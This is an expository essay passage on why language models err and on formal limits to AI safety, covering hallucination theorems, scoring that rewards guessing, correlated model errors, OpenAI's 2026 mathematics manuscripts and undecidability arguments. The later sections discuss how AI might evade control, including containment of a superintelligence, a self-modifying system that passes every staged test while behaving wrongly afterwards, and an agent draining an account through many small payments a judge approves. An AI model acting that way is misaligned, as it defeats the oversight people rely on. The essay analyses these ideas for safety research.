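Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this distinction to argue that diagonal arguments cannot explain the practical problems of language models. They accept the negative result and even strengthen it, by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. (No program can compute that set, since such a program would be a model without errors.) They then prove that, whatever the correct answers are, there is a training procedure that makes the probability of error as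 small as anyone likes. This requires three assumptions:

- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, the developer also needs a limit on how often long questions occur.

The procedure in the proof is rote memorisation. The model stores every question and answer in its training data, and outputs nothing for any other question. With enough data, it has stored all the common questions, and the rest rarely come up.

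If questions use an alphabet of 27 characters and only one in a hundred is longer than 20 characters, the formula in the proof requires nearly 10³⁴ training examples to guarantee an error rate a little above 2%. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about how language works, the amount of data every procedure needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They do not recommend memorisation in practice, and they expect realistic assumptions to lower the requirement.

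They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the fault lies in the data or the algorithm, not in the diagonal argument. They are right to rule out the diagonal argument, but "the data" here includes data that nobody could ever collect, so errors might still be unavoidable in practice. A low error rate also protects only people who ask typical questions. It offers no protection against someone who deliberately searches for questions on which the model fails.

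### When the world differs from the training data

The computer scientist Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the assumption that future questions will resemble the training data. He argues that an intelligent system has to deal with an open world, in which new tasks keep appearing and old regularities may break down. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day, concludes that this will always happen, and is then slaughtered.

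Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts its training data, and more training can correct this. In false generalisation, it extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern does not hold, and he considers this inevitable. Adding a second model to check the first would not solve the problem, because the checker also has to generalise. A useful system also cannot decline every unfamiliar question. For example, if someone tells it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2.

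This is Hume's problem of induction, which also underlies Peirce's example of the beans. It applies to people as much as to machines. Bowen Xu's own example of a false generalisation is the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. His argument shows that past data cannot guarantee a correct answer, but not that a wrong answer is inevitable. The turkey would have been right on the same evidence if the farmer had spared it.

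How often the world departs from the training data is an empirical question. Mohsin and colleagues report that in fast-changing fields more than half of time-sensitive facts can go out of date within months. Bowen Xu does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination. A model that can look up current sources can avoid outdated answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Statistical arguments have the advantage of predicting how often a model will hallucinate and about what. Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict the text in a large collection, a stage called pretraining. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a base model that predicts text well will produce falsehoods about some facts at or above a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors.

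The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Turing, though not to his work on computability. Suppose someone records every fact in a random sample of documents, each time it appears, and a fifth of the records are of facts that appeared only once. Turing's method then estimates that about a fifth of the facts in future documents will be new. To predict those documents accurately, a model must give about a fifth of its probability to facts that were not in the earlier ones. But if the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, the earlier documents give no evidence about which of the new statements are true. A random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365, so nearly a fifth of the model's birthday statements will be false.

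The argument assumes that the model is calibrated. In this context, that means that if we group together statements to which the model gives the same probability, each group makes up the same share of the model's output as of real text. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that respond to questions and may answer "I don't know". For random, independent facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

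error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question no other example answers. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, E is 364 and N is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%.

Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. It gives no reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of well-known articles, or about systematic facts such as sums. Gödel's theorem is about arithmetic and does not apply to facts such as people's birthdays.

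A model could avoid the bound by being badly calibrated, for example by always answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful alternative, a program that answers only what its calculator and its database of questions and answers cover, and declines everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. They say that a model innovates if it gives some probability to statements outside its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that never innovates never hallucinates. They prove that a model that does innovate will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone will not stop this. If one in a thousand unseen statements is true, a model that produces unseen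 statements 5% of the time will on average produce falsehoods just under 5% of the time.

This argument assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can correctly produce a sum it has never seen. The argument does not show that producing new statements in this way is risky.

Kalai and colleagues also relate producing an answer to the simpler task of recognising one. Any base model can sort statements into valid and invalid by accepting those it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that when wrong statements greatly outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated, its error rate in producing statements is at least about twice its error rate in sorting them. If the model recognises correct birthdays no better than chance, nearly all the birthdays it produces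 will be wrong. So anything that makes valid answers hard to recognise also causes hallucinations, including facts with no pattern, a model badly suited to the task, and hard computational problems such as breaking a code.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it more helpful and accurate. This stage, called post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want their models to do well on standard tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

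They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the test's instructions should state. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t.

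Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is certain to answer 60 of them correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 40, it can expect 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 60 |
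| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −180 | 60 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) The usual scoring method, in the first row, ranks the model that makes 28 mistakes above the one that makes none. A hallucination rate is also hard to interpret on its own, because a rate of 0% could come from a model that answers 60 of 100 questions or from one that answers none. A test therefore needs to report how often the model abstains as well.

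This argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not how many hallucinations the tests cause. Changing the scoring helps only if the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones, and there is some evidence that post-training makes this harder. On a multiple-choice exam, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned probabilities to its answers that closely matched how often they were right. After post-training, they matched much less closely.

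### Which explanation fits the errors

If computability limits caused most hallucinations, models would mainly go wrong on questions about how programs behave and on problems that require enormous computation. How often a fact appeared in the training data would make little difference. If the statistical account is right, models should go wrong mainly on obscure facts and rarely on famous ones.

Available measurements support the statistical account. Mohsin and colleagues report that when users asked GPT-4 about people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than ten views a day, less than 40% of its factual claims were correct, compared with over 90% for very well-known people. Neither group of questions is harder in Turing's sense, since a short program could store either set of answers. Errors in the training data also contribute. Mohsin and colleagues report that 2–3% of the claims in common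 collections of web text are demonstrably false.

Other mistakes come from the design of a particular model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. Counting letters is easy for a computer, but language models process text in chunks, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so the letters are not directly available to them. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. No theorem about what programs can compute predicts that one of these models would fail and the other succeed.

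These results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so they are evidence about the causes of errors but not estimates of how often 2026 models hallucinate or abstain. How much each cause contributes could also change as people give AI systems harder problems in mathematics and software, where undecidability and long computations matter more. Even then, a system could abstain on questions it cannot settle, unless its training has taught it to guess or it misjudges how likely its guess is to be right.

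## Whether people and machines are equally fallible

A pharmacist who miscounts tablets and a chatbot that invents a birthday are both fallible. Whether they are equally fallible depends on which of four claims one has in mind:

- People and machines are both able to be wrong.
- They face the same unsolvable problems.
- They are wrong equally often on the same questions.
- They are equally good at finding and correcting their mistakes.

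Saying that people and machines can both be wrong tells us little, since the same is true of a careful mathematician and someone who answers by tossing a coin. Whether people and machines face the same unsolvable problems depends on whether mechanism, the view that the human mind is a machine, is true. Error rates and skill at correcting mistakes vary from person to person and from program to program, so we can compare them only by measuring.

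A reasoner can also do badly on one of these measures and well on the other. Suppose a clerk makes a mistake in 10% of her accounts but finds and corrects 90% of these mistakes. Her colleague makes a mistake in only 2% of his accounts but never finds any. Mistakes remain in 1% of her accounts and 2% of his.

### The limit that people and machines share

The best argument that people and machines are equally fallible is that people are finite too. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, argues that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system has at least one theorem that it cannot produce. He applies this to language models and accepts the objection that it also applies to people, if human mathematical reasoning is a system of this kind. He does not claim that language models are specially limited. He thinks the result still matters because no architecture, training or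 added checker removes the limit, and designers of security-critical systems need to know this.

Buono's concession follows from Gödel's theorem if mechanism is true and ideal human reasoning is consistent, but his proof is unreliable. He states in the draft that a program can decide whether a sentence is derivable in a system by listing all the derivations, but if the sentence has no derivation, the search may never end. He also claims that a system cannot produce the statement that it has limits, but Peano arithmetic comes very close to doing so, since it proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence.

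If people are machines, they face the same unsolvable classes of problems as computers do, but a person and a computer may fail on different questions within those classes. Each program has its own D, which another program may handle correctly.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch argues for a deeper kind of equality. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people can explain anything that can be explained, and that a true AI would be a "universal explainer" of the same kind. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that such an AI is possible because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can be programmed to imitate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does. In his view, people are special because they create new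 explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He would count a program as an artificial general intelligence only if it could do this too, and he would consider any such program a person.

If Deutsch is right, people and such machines differ only in speed and memory, and people can make up the difference by using computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. Both would also be fallible, because both would learn by making guesses that might be wrong.

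Critics reply that a large enough difference in memory amounts to a difference in kind. A person cannot wipe her brain and load a new program into it. Some theories may be too big to fit in her head, or may need concepts that human brains cannot form. With a computer's help she could carry out every step of a calculation that used such a theory, but she might not understand the theory any better. Deutsch's argument depends on explanation being universal in the way that computation is. Turing proved that one machine can imitate every other, but no one has proved anything comparable about explanation.

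Deutsch's claim is about what people and machines could eventually explain. Even if he is right, one could still make mistakes more often than the other. Two computers may be able to run the same programs even if a faulty memory chip makes one of them garble a result every hour. Deutsch also limits his claim to programs that create explanations as people do. He wrote in 2012 that nobody had made any progress towards such a program, and his argument does not determine whether today's language models qualify.

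### Chess endings with known answers

Chess is useful for comparing the error rates of people and machines because computers have completely solved positions with only a few pieces left. A tablebase lists, for each such position, whether White wins, Black wins or the game is drawn if both sides play their best moves. Programmers build it by working backwards from finished games, without guesswork. A computer that looks up its moves in the table is infallible on this set of positions, unless the table or the hardware has a fault. The set is so large that the tables for seven pieces take up more than a hundred terabytes.

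People make mistakes in the same endings. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to grade 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

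The rate of blunders depended strongly on β, the share of the legal moves in a position that were blunders. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model fits the data quite well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the probability of a blunder is

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The formula fit best with c at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. These values give the following rates.

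| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

If mechanism is true, the amateurs, the top players and the computer all share the limits that Gödel and Turing discovered. Yet in positions where half the moves are blunders, the amateurs blunder about six times as often as the top players, and the computer never does. The shared limits therefore do not determine how often each of them errs.

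The comparison puts the amateurs at a disadvantage, because they had three minutes each for a whole game and, unlike the computer, no tablebase. A person who could look up her moves in a tablebase would play as well as the computer, apart from occasional misreadings.

In chess, the difficulty of a position predicts blunders better than the player's skill does. A player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200. But when Anderson and colleagues tried to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves played were blunders, the players' ratings alone predicted correctly only 55% of the time, against 73% for β, the share of available moves that are blunders. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when β was 90% than players rated 1200 did when it was 30%. In a few positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones. It therefore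 makes no sense to ask whether two reasoners err equally often without specifying the questions. For example, a schoolchild would have done better than DeepSeek-V3 at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

People also have trouble telling where others will go wrong. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 volunteers pairs of positions from real games and asked in which one White had blundered. The volunteers chose correctly 69% of the time. A program was right 79% of the time, though it used a tablebase.

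### Errors that experts overlooked

Mathematicians have no tablebase for their research, so their mistakes are harder to count. One recent count comes from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. According to a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. People then reviewed the whole set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

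This is not a general error rate for mathematicians, because the problems were new and exceptionally hard, and few people besides their authors had tried them. According to systems-analysis.ru, the revision also changed the procedures for grading answers, so some of the errors may not have been mathematical. But the vetting had missed all of them. A machine helped to find them, and people decided which of the suspected errors it flagged were real. Before the correction, a model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key would have been marked wrong.

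Published proofs contain errors too, and some have lasted for years. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Around 1990 Voevodsky, who doubted that arithmetic is consistent, published a theorem about higher categories with Mikhail Kapranov. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but Voevodsky went on believing it until 2013. Mistakes like this led him to work on having computers check proofs.

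These cases show that experts and referees can miss an error for a long time, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require rechecking a random sample of published proofs. This would be slow, because Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The article also describes mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade proofs by AI systems. They followed journal practice and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, but some proofs were so close to this line that the final scores were slightly uncertain. An error rate for proofs therefore depends on how large a flaw counts as an error.

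### How mistakes add up over long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their reliability by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs for them. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% chance, the tasks had to be as short as 27 minutes.

These figures are now out of date. On a revised set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the same model at 320 minutes for 50% success. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. But the older pair of figures still helps show how errors add up.

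Suppose the model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step of a task, and longer tasks simply have more steps. The chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69. Tasks at the 50% mark should therefore be about three times as long as those at the 80% mark. A different error rate would change both step counts but barely affect their ratio. METR's figures are 289 minutes at the 50% mark and 27 minutes at the 80% mark, a ratio of almost 11.

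Tasks of unequal difficulty could produce this. Suppose 30% of the tasks of every length are hard, with a 3% chance of a fatal mistake per step, and the other 70% are easy, with a 0.1% chance. At 30 steps, the model finishes 40% of the hard tasks and 97% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 336 steps, it finishes almost none of the hard tasks but still finishes 71% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. The ratio of the two lengths is about 11. The hard tasks bring the success rate down early, and after that it falls slowly because the model is reliable on the easy ones.

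Other explanations are possible. A model may notice and repair some of its mistakes, and METR estimates its figures from a curve fitted to many results. But a single error rate per step cannot describe a model whose success falls in this way, just as a single blunder rate cannot describe a chess player. METR's figures also don't show whether people are more reliable, because the length of a task is the time a skilled person takes to do it, not a measure of how often skilled people fail at it.

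### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its central part, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. The kernel can be fairly small, even when the programs that search for proofs are enormous. A mathematician or a language model may arrive at a proof by guesswork, but the kernel rejects it if any step is invalid.

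Buono points out that a language model combined with the kernel of a proof assistant is still a finite system with unprovable sentences. He infers that an attacker could use these gaps to make it crash, run forever or produce incorrect results. The claim about incorrect results does not follow, because a system can be unable to prove some sentences without proving any false ones.

A checked proof can still mislead, probably most often because its formal statement is faulty. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, the proof assistant that OpenAI uses, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who forgot this could write a formula that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. Epoch AI recently compiled 68 problems in Lean, taking 50 of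 the statements from a Google collection and having AI write the other 18. These 18 passed a first review, but Epoch warns that they may still contain errors.

Axioms are another weak point. A user can add an axiom that is false or that asserts the difficult part of the theorem. Lean can list the axioms behind any result, so a reader can check for such additions, but the reader must still trust the standard axioms.

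The kernel is also a program that people wrote, and it may have bugs. The developers of Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, keep a public list of bugs that could have let someone prove a falsehood. One was in a fast evaluation routine that mishandled data types with more than 255 cases, and a short file could exploit it to prove a contradiction. A hardware fault could in principle have the same effect. Rechecking the proof on a different computer, with a kernel that someone else wrote, makes both kinds of failure much less likely.

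### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results by its models, some with such checks and some without. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten results released in August, each with a Lean proof written by the model. The problems had been open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

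On 6 October OpenAI published far more results, produced by an unreleased model, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results might be wrong.

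OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

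Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only errors found within a day, so the true rate could be far higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

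OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If a human review takes half a year, a model can produce proofs far faster than people can check them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, one of the mathematicians behind the consistent reasoning paradox, compared the two. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the team found the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI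 said its models might have come up with two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but people who read the paper to learn why are studying an argument that no proof checker has verified.

Sometimes outsiders cannot check anything. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

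### When checkers make the same mistakes

If one checker is unreliable, several may do better. Suppose that three checkers each misjudge 5% of proofs, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

If three checkers are each wrong about 5% of proofs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. If half of each checker's errors come from proofs that mislead all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.7% of the time, so nearly half of the reduction in errors is lost.

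Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 349 models, two models that were both wrong would have picked the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance. Every pair did so more often. Models agreed more on their errors when they had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size.

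Shared errors can make majority voting much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models outvoting strong ones could explain some of this gap. But 15 independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time, so shared errors must have caused many of the majority's mistakes. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could tell which model to believe without already knowing the answer.

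Models can agree on wrong answers without thinking alike. If 90% of the people who get a question wrong choose the same tempting option, two people who answer independently and both get it wrong will agree more than 80% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating from other models how attractive each wrong answer is, then testing whether a given pair agrees more than that would predict. The correction helps explain the errors, but a tempting wrong answer does as much harm to a majority vote among models as a flaw they share.

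There is some evidence that people's errors coincide less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If forecasters are equally accurate and have no common bias, averaging n of them multiplies the expected squared error by

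(1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

where r is the correlation. For three forecasters this is 0.85 when r is 0.77, but 0.47 when r is 0.2. Adding more models could never bring it below 0.77, while a large enough crowd of people would bring it close to 0.2.

This comparison may exaggerate the difference. Forecast errors also coincide when the outcome is unpredictable. For example, two people who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads are off by the same amount on every toss. The human figures come from earlier research, so they are comparable only if the questions were roughly as unpredictable in both studies. People can also share an error for a long time, as mathematicians did with Kempe's proof.

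*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors. This may be because good models avoid the easy mistakes and err mainly on questions that mislead everybody. Wrong answer keys would have the same effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would appear to share an error. FrontierMath shows that wrong keys can be common, at least in very hard tests.

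Checkers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A proof kernel doesn't share a language model's error patterns, so it will reject a sign error that a second model might repeat. But the kernel, the model and the mathematician may all rely on the same formal statement. If that statement doesn't match the intended claim, checking the proof again will not reveal the mistake.

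## What the limits imply for advanced AI

A proof checker can guarantee that a theorem follows from its axioms. Developers would like a similar guarantee that an AI system will not harm anyone, but some researchers argue from Turing's theorem that this is impossible. Other common conclusions are that Gödel's and Turing's theorems set an upper limit on what AI can do, that a fallible AI would be harmless or would accept correction, and that machines will always need human judgement.

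### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

Suppose a developer chooses an exact definition of "safe" under which a program that never outputs anything is safe. Let B be an unsafe program, and suppose a checker correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe.

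1. Given a program P and an input x, write a new program M. Whatever input M receives, it first runs P on x and ignores the result. If that run ends, M does whatever B would do with M's input.
2. If P halts on x, M behaves exactly like B, so it is unsafe. If P loops, M never outputs anything, so it is safe.
3. The checker's verdict on M therefore reveals whether P halts on x. No program can determine this for every P and x, so there is no such checker.

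If a program without output counts as unsafe, the same proof works with a safe program in place of B.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that approves every safe program and rejects every unsafe one, but it allows a checker that rejects every unsafe program along with some safe ones. For example, a checker could approve only programs that contain no instruction for sending data over a network. This check is possible because the theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. The checker would never approve a program that sends data, but it would reject some harmless programs that contain the instruction and never execute it.

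### Predicting harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied Turing's theorem to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They asked whether a program could always predict if running another program would harm people. Given any program P and input x, we can write a second program that runs P on x in isolation and, if that run ends, carries out an explicit procedure for harming people. The second program causes harm exactly when P halts on x, so a program that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, where containing it means stopping it whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise.

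Containment requires "letting it act otherwise", so a guard who stops every program she cannot clear does not achieve it. She prevents all the harm, but she also stops some harmless programs. In the imagined program, the harm begins at a single step, so a guard who watched the run and cut the power at that step would prevent the harm without having predicted it. She would fail if she could not recognise a harmful step in time, for instance because the harm came from a long series of ordinary-looking emails. This problem is serious, but it does not come from Turing's theorem.

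*On Controllability of AI* (2020) also considers powerful AI impossible to contain, but it notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds only for arbitrary programs. A general method has to handle every possible program, while a developer needs an answer about only one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with small Turing machines. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the machines with five states would ever halt. The Busy Beaver Challenge has since settled all of these cases, although no single method works for machines of every size.

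*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But a phone can run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still predict most of what it does. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that people use their phones every day without worrying, although nobody has proved that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would be the superintelligence's abilities and its capacity to adapt, since the halting problem is just as undecidable for phones.

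### Designs that come with proofs

Developers can build an AI program together with a proof that it is safe, rather than trying to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can determine for every AI system whether it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its designers intended. But they point out that developers can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems, each with its own proof.

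One such design is a filter. Suppose a program called the judge can determine whether any output is acceptable. The AI computes an output and passes it to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system outputs a harmless standard reply instead. The system therefore produces only acceptable outputs, provided that the AI always finishes its computation. An ordinary neural network does, because it has a fixed number of layers and each takes a fixed number of steps.

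If the inputs also have a fixed size, one could in principle test them all. But there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels, so the filter is far more practical.

Exhaustive testing requires both that a program always halts and that its inputs are limited in size. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and outputs something harmful if P has stopped by then and something harmless if not. It halts on every n, but it is harmless for every n exactly when P never halts. A guarantee of halting therefore does not make safety decidable when inputs can be arbitrarily large, because a general test for safety would also solve the halting problem.

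*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also discusses agents, which are systems that call a language model in a loop. The loop may run forever even though each call ends, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. A judge that assesses one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many calls. For example, it might approve every payment below $100 and let an agent empty an account through a thousand small payments. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but does not make the system aligned.

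### Systems that change themselves

A proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concedes that one can check a single fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long. He then considers a rule that turns each version of a system into the next and makes at least one safe version unsafe. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under some technical conditions, no program can determine for every version whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

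Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. This does not follow. A thermostat could rewrite all its rules every night except the last line, which it cannot edit and which keeps the target temperature between 15 and 25 degrees. Its behaviour could keep changing forever, but the target would never rise above 25. He recognises that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, but says that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. It does, but giving up the power to edit one line is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up all change.

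The problem is harder if the system may replace its safeguards too. It might then try to prove that the proofs its successor relies on can be trusted, but by Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove this about its own methods of proof.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows how an unsafe system can pass every test at every stage. Suppose the tests at stage t use the inputs from 0 to t. A system could behave correctly on all of these and wrongly on every later input, and each update could move the boundary up by one. This is a good warning about testing, but he extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can inspect only finitely many inputs. However, a verifier can also read the code. If a program outputs the remainder after dividing its input by 100, a verifier can prove from the code that the output is always below 100, without trying any inputs.

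Another proposal is to have one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This objection may apply to a supervisor that must work out for itself how the other system will behave. But if the supervised system has to supply a proof with each proposed change, a small proof kernel can check it. He also discusses this arrangement and rightly says that it prevents the system from making safe changes whose proofs are too long.

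### What the proofs leave out

The best evidence that such proofs work in practice comes from conventional software. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. Its developers used a proof assistant to prove that its code does exactly what a formal specification describes. The project's page *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional error in the 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed that proof in 2009, while the team has found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code over the same period.

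Programmers can write verifiable software even in a language that also allows programs nobody can verify. The formally verified seL4 kernel, for example, is written mostly in C, in which one can write any program if memory is unlimited. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that formal verification is useless for containing a superintelligence, partly because programmers would write it in a language of this kind, but seL4 shows that using such a language does not rule out verification.

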